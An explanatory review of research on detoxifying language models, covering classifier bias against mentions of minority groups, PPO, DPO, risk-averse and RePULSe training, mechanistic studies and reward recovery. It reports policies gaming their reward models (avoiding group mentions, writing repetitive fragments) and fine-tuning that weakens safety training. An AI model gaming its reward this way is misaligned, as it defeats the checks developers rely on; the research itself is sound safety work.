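| Continuation | Classifier's score | Reference model | Policy, β = 0.25 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, group not named | 0.13 | 85% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
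| Harmless, group named | 0.40 | 10% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Insult | 0.95 | 5% | 0.2% | about 0% |

Both policies now produce almost no insults, but the one with β at 0.1 also rarely mentions the group. Readers would find harmless continuations equally harmless whether or not they mention the group, but the average toxicity score falls when those that mention it become rarer, so their loss looks like progress on a toxicity test.

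A filter that drops texts scoring 0.5 or more would have kept both harmless kinds of text. Using the full score as a reward pushes the model to avoid the topic, even when the bias is modest.

The KL penalty does little to protect rare topics. A policy that never named the group but otherwise kept the reference model's proportions would have a KL divergence of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.01, which is less than the gain in average reward of about 0.02.

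### What filtering and steering did to text about minorities

Xu and colleagues reduced the toxicity of a medium-sized GPT-2 by training it further on non-toxic comments, steering it with PPLM or GeDi, or keeping only the least toxic of ten samples. They then measured the models' perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A model with higher perplexity on such tweets is less likely to write similar text. Some of the rise probably occurred because the methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets, though that applies to both sets of tweets.

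Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowdworkers also compared the treated models' continuations with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. After prompts in African-American English, every treated model changed the subject more often than GPT-2 did. Xu and colleagues argue that this could force speakers of the dialect to switch to another kind of English to get useful answers. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

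Welbl and colleagues found similar effects from filtering the training data. They measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and ethnic groups from BOLD, the Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset. Their untreated model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for female actors than for male actors. It also raised the loss more for ethnic minorities than for European Americans, and most for Hispanic Americans, although the untreated model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans best. Filtering therefore both introduced new biases and worsened existing ones.

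In the same study, mentions of certain groups made up a larger share of high-scoring continuations as real toxicity became rarer. In the untreated model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those with a toxicity score above 0.5. For the model with the strictest data filter, the share among high-scoring continuations was 30.2%. For "muslim", it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model didn't necessarily write "gay" more often, since an 86% fall in the total number of high-scoring continuations would produce the same change if the number containing the word stayed constant. But a developer who kept optimising the score at that point would be training heavily against one word. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and found that only 34% were clearly toxic, while 32% were false alarms and the rest were unclear.

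A biased classifier can also exaggerate differences between groups of users. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and generated several continuations of each. For the filtered model, toxicity probability was 22% after tweets in African-American English and 14% after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters saw no such gap, with average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, but the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so the sample was too small to detect a modest difference.

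Loss and perplexity can miss even an extreme bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than:

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter lets a text about women through only once in 100 million attempts. The model would almost never produce such a text, yet for a text of 100 tokens the loss would rise by at most ln(100 million) / 100 ≈ 0.18 per token, which raises perplexity by about 20%. A small rise in loss for one group therefore doesn't show that bias is low, although a large rise is evidence of bias.

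Neither study tested reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues blame the biased data rather than any particular technique. The worked example supports them, since any method that reduces text with high toxicity scores will also reduce harmless text that the classifier scores too high. The size of the effect with PPO is still unknown.

### Replacing one word at a time

One remedy is to measure what each word contributes by changing only that word. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, do this in four steps:

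1. Hide the word in a sentence.
2. Have a masked language model, which fills gaps in text, suggest likely replacements.
3. Subtract the average toxicity score of the new sentences from the score of the original.
4. Average the difference over all the sentences that contain the word.

Written as a formula, the average treatment effect (ATE) of a word w is:

ATE(w) = E over sentences s containing w of [f(s) − E over replacements w′ of f(s′)]

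Here E is an average, f is the classifier's score, and s′ is the sentence with w′ in place of w. In the paper's example, a sentence that calls the members of one gender stupid scores 0.92. Replacing the gender with other words gives an average score of 0.88, so the gender contributes 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" gives an average of 0.05, so the insult contributes 0.87.

Madhavan and colleagues computed such effects with three versions of HateBERT, an abusive-language classifier. The highest effect from any version was 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim" and 0.05 for "Black".

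The method measures a word's effect on the classifier's score, not its effect on readers. With the classifier that misses 40% of insults, replacing the name changes nothing in the 33 comments that contain the name and a recognised insult, because the score stays near 1. In the other 67, it lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.13. The ATE is therefore 0.67 × 0.27 = 0.18, which is much smaller than the raw gap of 0.44, but the true effect is zero. Replacing the name in a harmless sentence measures the classifier's bias but doesn't remove it.

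Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, prove that the error has a limit under certain assumptions. They give each word a score equal to the share of sentences containing it that are toxic, and each sentence the highest score among its words. Let p be the score of a group's name. They assume that every toxic sentence with the name also contains a word with a higher score, and that the replacement never scores higher than the rest of the sentence. Replacing the name in a toxic sentence then changes nothing. In the remaining sentences, a share of 1 − p, it lowers the score by at most p. Therefore:

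ATE ≤ p · (1 − p) ≤ 0.25

For the name in the example, p is 0.6 and the limit is 0.24. The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because an effect of 0.24 is large for a word that contributes nothing to toxicity. The first assumption also nearly presupposes that the name is harmless, and it fails for hostile sentences with no rude words, where the name may well have the highest score.

Their experiments compare ordinary scores with ATEs for several simple classifiers. With logistic regression on one dataset, "gay" fell from 0.47 to 0.17 and "Black" from 0.30 to 0.11. With a small neural network, "gay" fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but "Black" rose from 0.00 to 0.06. The tables list only group names, and a method that lowered the score of every word would also produce these drops. A better test would check whether insults keep their high scores.

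Madhavan and colleagues stored each word's effect in a table and scored a sentence by the sum or the maximum of its words' effects. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's OPT to write continuations with lower scores, whereas Madhavan and Wadhawan trained no language model. Looking up words in a table is much faster than running a classifier, but each word has the same effect in every sentence, so "stupid" counts equally against "You are stupid" and "You aren't stupid".

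The improvement was moderate. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 17.9% to 10.8% when the prompt and continuation were scored together, and from 26.9% to 19.1% when the continuation was scored alone. Only the second pair is comparable with the 17% that Gehman and colleagues reported for PPLM, because that figure is also based on the continuation alone. On toxic prompts, the rate hardly changed (74.9% before and 75.7% after).

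Madhavan and colleagues also tested for side effects on BOLD and found that loss on sentences about protected groups rose less than in the models of Welbl and colleagues. This is encouraging, but Welbl and colleagues used a different model and reduced toxicity more, and weaker detoxification should have smaller side effects whatever score it uses. Both ATE papers acknowledge that the method still depends on a biased classifier and doesn't eliminate the problem.

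### Looking for causes inside the network

CausalDetox, the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes of toxicity in the network's attention heads instead of in single words. It ranks the heads by an estimate of their probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P(the text is toxic with the head's signal, and not toxic without it)

The researchers estimate a lower bound on this probability because nobody can observe the same text both with and without the signal. A head that responds to the topic of immigration might predict toxicity well without contributing to it. A second network therefore summarises what all the heads have in common for each prompt, such as its topic and style, and the estimate accounts for that summary. Wang and colleagues present this as a principled way to select heads and don't claim to have fully identified the causes of toxic output.

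The steering step then uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same meaning, and shifts the selected heads by the average difference between the two. Both sentences in a pair should be about the same group, so the difference should contain little information about the group. This resembles replacing a word in a sentence, but it can also deal with hostility that spreads over the whole sentence.

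With the attention heads that CausalDetox selected, the average toxicity score of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.250 to 0.183 on sentences based on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minorities, and perplexity stayed at 13.0. When the researchers instead chose heads by how well they predict toxicity, the score fell only to 0.208 and perplexity rose to 19.4.

Fine-tuning without steering lowered toxicity to 0.220, but that improvement is smaller than the ±0.034 reported for the untreated model's score, so it could be noise. It also isn't obvious why this training should reduce toxicity on its own. The objective ties the selected heads more closely to toxicity, which should make steering more precise but wouldn't necessarily make the output less toxic. Fine-tuning combined with steering 36 heads lowered toxicity to 0.169.

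In a human check on 60 texts, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of about three texts.

The main results cover toxicity and fluency, and don't show whether the treated models write about minorities as often or as well as before. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the documentation for Detoxify, which produces the automatic scores, warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups". A model that avoided certain groups could therefore score well in this evaluation too.

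### Reinforce-Detoxify: a reward model with six tasks

Faal and colleagues designed Reinforce-Detoxify to correct the bias in the reward itself. They started from BERT, a network with 110 million parameters, and trained it on 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw had released for research on this very bias. BERT learned six tasks:

1. Decide whether a comment is toxic.
2. Identify the type of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult.
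3. Identify any gender that the comment mentions.
4. Do the same for religion.
5. Do the same for race or ethnicity.
6. Do the same for sexual orientation.

The tasks share most of the network, but each has its own output layer. Training made two passes over tasks 2 to 6, then three passes over all six tasks. Only the first task supplies the reward, which is positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text.

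The extra tasks are meant to teach the network to recognise mentions of a religion, so that it is less likely to confuse them with abuse. The training doesn't guarantee this, because the toxicity output can also use the information about religion, and the extra tasks may even make that information easier to use.

The six-task model classified comments better than a version trained only on the first task, with an F1 score of 0.89 instead of 0.77. It found 90% of the toxic comments, up from 71%, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, up from 83%. But these are averages over all comments. Faal and colleagues don't report how often each version flagged harmless comments about particular groups, which is the error they set out to reduce, so the remaining false alarms could still be concentrated on comments about minorities.

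They then used PPO to train a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The KL penalty adjusted itself during training to hold the divergence near 18. Avoiding a topic that occurs in 10% of texts would use up only 0.105 of this. The test used 2,000 non-toxic and 2,000 toxic prompts, with 20 continuations each:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
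|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.357 | 23.4% | 70.0% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.287 | 13.9% | 45.4% |
| PPLM | 0.426 | 33.7% | 65.7% |
| DExperts | 0.343 | 21.6% | 66.8% |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.118 | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Perspective API graded the output, so the fall from 23.4% to 0.5% didn't come simply from the policy exploiting errors unique to its own reward model. But the two classifiers may share errors, because both were trained on comments that Jigsaw collected.

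The comparison with other methods is less convincing. PPLM made GPT-2 more toxic on harmless prompts and DExperts barely helped, although both had greatly reduced toxicity in earlier tests. These baselines probably had poor settings for this model, so Reinforce-Detoxify's better results are weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-tuned version of either.

### Results on prompts about social groups

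Faal and colleagues also tested the models on BOLD. They used its prompts about gender, race and religion (3,204, 7,657 and 639 sentences) and left out those about political ideology and professions. "Clean text" in this table means further training on non-toxic text:

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability: GPT-2 | Clean text | Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity: GPT-2 | Clean text | Reinforce-Detoxify |
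|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 29.8% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 87.4 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 24.8% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 20.9% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 87.9 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 45.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 77.3 | 95.1 |

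Toxicity fell by more than 90% for every group in the table. It fell least for prompts about Asian Americans, which started with one of the lowest rates and ended with the highest. GPT-2's gap of 7 percentage points between prompts about African and European Americans disappeared.

Faal and colleagues conclude that naming an identity in a prompt makes GPT-2's output more toxic, since its toxicity rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 23.4%. But the rate was also much higher for prompts about men and European Americans. Something else about the BOLD prompts may be responsible, or the classifier may overrate the toxicity of text about people in general.

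Perplexity rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion, and changed little or fell for the other groups. Faal and colleagues write that their method outperforms further training on clean text for all identities, but by their own perplexity figures it does not for men or for religion.

These perplexities also measure something different from those of Xu and colleagues, who tested how well a model predicts tweets that people had written about minorities. Faal and colleagues measured the fluency of what their model wrote. A model that smoothly changes the subject whenever a prompt mentions Islam would do badly on the first test but well on the second.

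The KL penalty was essential for fluency. Without it, the continuation of "Two Asian girls are talking about" soon became repetitions of "cour", and another continuation repeated "with the relationship" until the length limit. With the penalty, the two girls talked about a film and its studio, whereas the original GPT-2 had written about sex, drugs and violence.

### Did the corrected reward make the difference?

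Faal and colleagues compared the two reward models only as classifiers. They didn't train a policy with the single-task version, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the five extra tasks. Nearly all of it may have come from PPO. When Lu and colleagues used Perspective API's ordinary score as the reward, PPO cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 52% to 4.4%, so a fall of this size doesn't require a corrected reward.

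The BOLD results can't show whether the policy avoids mentioning minorities, because the prompts already mention them. The policy only writes the continuation, and it can get a low toxicity score by changing the subject to budgets or film studios. Avoidance would show up after neutral prompts, such as "My new neighbours are", where a model can mention a group or not.

To test this directly, one could train two policies that differ only in the reward model, count how often each mentions particular groups after neutral prompts, and compare both with GPT-2 before fine-tuning. People would also need to read the continuations that mention a group, since a drop in mentions is good if the missing ones were insults. If the six-task reward works as intended, the policy trained with it should stop insulting groups but still mention them in harmless contexts.

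## Which toxic outputs remain, and does the training last?

The toxic text that remains after reward-based training is likely to be text that the classifier misses or that the model writes too rarely for training to correct. Methods that concentrate on the worst outputs have made rare failures rarer in small models, but they are unproven in large ones. DPO leaves most of a network's capacity to produce toxic text in place, and further training on harmless instructions can undo much of the reduction in toxicity. In one small assistant, such training raised the share of toxic outputs from 1.1% to 8.8%.

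### Why rare failures survive

Quark's toxicity probability of 3.5% over 25 continuations means that the classifier still rated at least 0.14% of continuations as toxic, or 1,400 in a million. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a widely used model may answer billions of queries. Even a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

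Most training methods maximise the average reward, which hardly depends on rare texts. Suppose a harmless text has a reward of 0.95 and a toxic one 0.10. If toxic texts make up the last 0.14% of outputs, replacing them all with harmless ones raises the average by only 0.0012. Lowering the toxicity score of every harmless text by 0.002, which no reader would notice, raises the average by more.

Rare texts also seldom appear in training, and PPO and similar methods directly lower a text's probability only if the policy samples it. A batch of 64 samples would have an 85% chance of containing a toxic text at GPT-2 Large's original toxicity rate of about 2.9%, but only a 9% chance at a rate of 0.14%.

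A simplified calculation shows how much this slows training down. Suppose that the policy can write only one harmless and one toxic continuation, and that there is no KL penalty. If p is the probability of the toxic one, the average update changes it by roughly:

Change in p ≈ −c · p²

The constant c depends on the learning rate and the gap in reward. One factor of p appears because toxic samples are rare, and the other because changing a raw score barely moves a small probability. Under this rule, 1/p grows at a steady rate. Going from 3% to 0.15% raises 1/p from 33 to 667. The next halving, to 0.075%, raises it by another 667, so it takes more training than the entire drop from 3% to 0.15%. Real networks may do better, because an update against one insult can also make similar insults less likely.

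A KL penalty limits how far training can lower the probability of a toxic continuation, however long it runs. With β at 0.25 and the rewards above, the target policy lowers the toxic continuation's probability relative to the harmless one's by a factor of about 30, since exp(0.85/0.25) ≈ 30. The minimum is therefore about 0.1%, down from 2.9% before training.

### Training on the worst outputs

One remedy is to maximise something other than the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward of the worst share α of outputs:

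CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

Here R is the reward, and q_α is the reward that a share α of the outputs do not exceed. These two invented models each write ten continuations:

| | Rewards | Average | CVaR, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | eight of 0.90, two of 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Model B | nine of 0.98, one of 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Model B has the better average, although one of its ten texts is abusive. By CVaR, model A is much better.

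*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) built this idea into PPO by eventually training only on the samples with the lowest rewards. The method starts with a model already fine-tuned on non-toxic text, uses every sample in the early rounds, and then drops the highest-reward samples at a steady rate, because a policy trained only on the worst samples from the start would have few successful examples to learn from. For example, in a run of 100 rounds with α = 20%, the policy might train on all samples until round 30, on the worst 60% around round 62, and on the worst 20% from round 95.

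The experiments used the smallest GPT-2. The table gives average scores on the most difficult test prompts, and higher scores mean less toxic continuations. The scores are raw classifier outputs, so they can exceed 1.

| Method | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| PPO | 1.69 | 2.56 |
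| Risk-averse PPO | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The gain over ordinary PPO is more than three times the standard deviation across training runs, and the text was about as varied. In one example, the ordinary PPO model continued the prompt "YEC is a stupid, unthinking" with "rancid, hateful, and racist website", while the risk-averse model continued it with "decision. Be accountable and fix it." The comparison with Quark is less informative because the Quark results come from an existing, larger model trained on Perspective API's scores.

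In a related experiment on film reviews, increasing risk aversion by lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the average sentiment score from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also worsened perplexity, which rose from 46.3 to 48.6.

These results come from difficult prompts, many of them already rude. They don't show that the method removes rare insults after ordinary prompts. It may not, because the training samples come from the policy. If 0.14% of them are toxic and training keeps the worst 20%, fewer than 1% of the kept samples are toxic. The rest are harmless texts that scored slightly worse than other harmless texts.

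### Searching for rare failures

Zhao and colleagues deal with this problem by training a second language model, the proposal, to write what the policy should avoid. The proposal's target is:

σ(c) ∝ π(c) · exp(−b · r(c))

This resembles the target for exponential reward weighting, but the minus sign gives more weight to low rewards instead of high ones, and the constant b sets how much more. Suppose the policy writes harmless text 99% of the time (reward 1), mild rudeness 0.9% of the time (reward 0) and threats 0.1% of the time (reward −1). With b = 5, the target is 4% harmless text, 5% mild rudeness and 90% threats. The factor π(c) keeps the search close to what the policy might really write.

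The proposal only approximates its target, so each sample c gets a weight of σ(c)/q(c), where q(c) is the proposal's probability of generating c. The program rescales the weights in each batch to sum to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples keeps the average reward high, while a second loss term lowers the probability of the proposal's bad texts. In the two-continuation calculation, this second term reduces p at a rate proportional to p instead of p², so each halving of p takes the same amount of training.

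The proposal keeps training alongside the policy, so it can adapt as the policy's faults change. Zhao and colleagues chose a loss for it that encourages coverage of many kinds of bad text, because if the proposal found only one kind, the training would not reduce the others.

The first test of the method, RePULSe, used a problem small enough to solve exactly. A compressed GPT-2 continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which made it possible to add up the probability of every output that contained a word from a list of mostly swearwords. This total probability fell quickly and then almost stopped falling with PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method, but RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

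The larger tests used assistants with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. The rewards came from general preference models, and a bad output was any text that scored below a strict threshold, so the results cover more than toxicity. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad outputs, especially where bad outputs were rarest. It also made the models somewhat harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. Sampling from the proposal takes extra compute, so RePULSe achieved these results with only half as many policy updates as the other methods.

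However, that advantage depends on training until the other methods have almost stopped improving. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe did far worse than rivals that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder in models that already rarely write anything bad, such as the leading assistants. The proposal model is trained to produce harmful text, so a developer who used this method at scale would have to keep that model from leaking.

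Very low failure rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million samples without a failure. The larger tests of RePULSe used 10,000 to 50,000 samples per model. When toxic outputs are very rare, most of the texts that a toxicity classifier flags may be false alarms.

### What changes inside the network

A model that writes less abuse may have lost the ability to write it, or may have kept that ability but use it less. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO training to find out which had happened.

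They studied the neurons in the network's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately, unlike attention heads. Each neuron has two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. If x is the network's internal state, the block adds this to it:

Σ f(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ

The function f is near zero for negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. A neuron whose key matches the state therefore adds its value, which makes certain tokens more likely.

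Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the network's internal state, so that they could find the neurons that promote toxic words. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier. One of these promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". They trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one that PPLM had steered towards toxicity. The trained model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". Average toxicity on the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

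Many tiny adjustments in earlier neurons added up to a shift in the state that reached the toxic values, so that state matched the toxic keys less closely. The toxic values themselves hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by 10. If DPO had lowered a match from 2 to 0.2, this would bring it back to 2. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse, so the neurons could still produce toxic output. But the experiment doesn't prove that DPO reduced toxicity by lowering their activation, since amplifying them tenfold might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic.

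In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim directly. They took each model before DPO and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations they have after DPO. If quieting these neurons were the main mechanism, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as with DPO.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
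|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The original explanation accounts for about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Andrew Lee, first author of the earlier study, also co-wrote the correction.

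Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons came to contribute less to toxicity, and the others came to contribute more. Of the neurons that came to contribute less, some point towards toxicity and became less active, while others point away from it and became more active. Changing all of these neurons at once reproduced DPO's effect or came close to it in every model. But this meant copying the activations of more than half of the neurons, selected for having moved in the right direction, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

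In a better test, Yang and colleagues used no information from the trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by only 1%, up or down depending on each neuron's direction. This matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity in all four models. Perplexity stayed low, but a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text fell (from 0.225 to 0.196 for Llama).

Both studies measure toxicity along a single direction taken from the last layer. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that the toxicity direction in Llama 3.1 8B changes a lot from layer to layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of layers. A neuron in an early layer may therefore affect toxicity in ways that the last layer's direction doesn't capture.

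If the ability to write abuse survives DPO, developers might try to remove it. Atil and colleagues fine-tuned four models so that their internal states on toxic text became perpendicular to the toxicity direction in nine layers at once. Toxicity fell by a modest 6% to 24%, compared with 2% to 3% for a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) instead deletes the neurons that safe behaviour seems to depend on most, then retrains the model with DPO so that the behaviour relies less on a few neurons. Current methods for finding such neurons miss some and wrongly select others, according to the paper.

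### Do these findings apply to reward-weighted training?

The evidence comes from DPO. Yang and colleagues leave open whether supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work the same way, though they expect a similar pattern of small, widespread shifts. Lee and colleagues suspect that the shifts are small because training penalises divergence from the reference model. If so, PPO and Quark should behave like DPO, since both have a KL penalty. Reward-weighted fine-tuning in the strict sense has no KL penalty in its loss, and might make larger changes in fewer places.

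This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A KL penalty limits changes in the model's output probabilities, not in its parameters. A low learning rate and a short training run also keep parameters close to their starting values, and DPO needed only about 6,000 pairs here.

The broader conclusion that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text probably carries over to reward-weighted fine-tuning. With positive weights, this method never pushes directly against toxic text, so it is even less likely to remove the parts of the network that produce it. It is much less certain that the exact pattern of neurons carries over.

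### Harmless training can bring toxicity back

People often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, such as a new language or a particular kind of task. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured how this affects toxicity. They trained six assistants on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions and answers that isn't meant to contain anything toxic. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, a method that needs little compute and trains a small number of added parameters.

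The test had 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random ones from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 severely toxic ones, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. These are the shares of toxic outputs:

| Model | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after Dolly | Random prompts only: assistant | Random prompts only: after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
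| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six assistants. It returned almost to the level of the base model in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and rose well above it in Gemma 2B. It fell only in Llama 2, which had benefited least from its developer's training. The fall is 0.1 percentage points in the paper's text and 0.5 in its table, but either is too small to mean much.

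The random prompts are closer to ordinary use, and the changes on them are smaller in absolute terms. For Gemma 2 2B, 0.2% and 1.4% correspond to 2 and 14 toxic texts. These rates come from a hate speech classifier, so they aren't comparable with rates based on Perspective API.

Training on Dolly teaches a model to do what the prompt asks and gives it no practice in declining or softening a response, which may be why toxicity returned. If safe behaviour depends on many small shifts, as the studies of DPO suggest, even a little further training could cancel them with small shifts of its own. But nobody examined the internals of these six models to check whether this happened.

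Assistants that other people had fine-tuned and published varied unpredictably in toxicity. A version of Llama 2 trained to be "uncensored" produced toxic text for 10% of prompts, but a similar version of Gemma 2 2B did so for only 0.8%, hardly more than the original. Training on harmless instructions can bring back toxicity, but removing refusals evidently doesn't always do so.

Earlier work had found the same weakness in safety training more generally. Hawkins and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that training on harmless data could weaken the safeguards of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues mention cases where as few as 100 deliberately harmful examples were enough.

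All six assistants had been through general post-training, in which reducing toxicity was one goal among many. The results therefore don't show how long the effect of a pure toxicity reward lasts. One could test this by taking a model trained with PPO or Quark, fine-tuning it on Dolly, and repeating the original toxicity test. Until someone does, anyone who fine-tunes a detoxified model should assume that its old toxicity scores no longer apply.

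### Recovering the reward from a finished model

Companies rarely publish the rewards they train with, but outsiders can try to infer them from a model's behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. In theory, if a model has fully reached the target policy, anyone with access to its probabilities and the reference model's could use the formula behind DPO to calculate the rewards, up to the unknown β and a constant for each prompt. Real training stops short of the target, so researchers estimate the reward from examples.

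Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used PPO and a toxicity classifier to detoxify two small Pythia models. For each model, they then fitted a new reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text, using the non-toxic text to represent the trained model's behaviour and the toxic text to represent the original's. The fitted rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model.

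A stricter test is whether the recovered reward can replace the real one in training. These are toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Before PPO | PPO with the real reward | PPO with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The larger model provides little evidence, because even the real reward barely reduced its toxicity, and an effect that small is easy to match.

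The main obstacle is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards that classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They regard this variety as a strength because it reflects the range of human preferences, but it is a problem for an auditor. If every toxic example contains a swearword, a reward that penalises swearing and one that penalises contempt fit equally well, yet training on them would produce very different models.

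*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. The researchers split the examples into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. They then used PPO to train Llama 3.2 1B with the average reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model exploited errors in that reward and wrote repetitive fragments that broke off abruptly. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward.

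The distribution also became much narrower over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the ambiguity had shrunk. This is weaker support than the training test, because more data almost always narrows such a distribution, even around a wrong answer. The recovered reward is also a weighted sum of features from the network, so it can't represent every rule that a classifier might follow. An auditor checking whether a company's reward had penalized harmless mentions of a religion would need examples of such mentions, and would still have to test the recovered reward by training a model with it.
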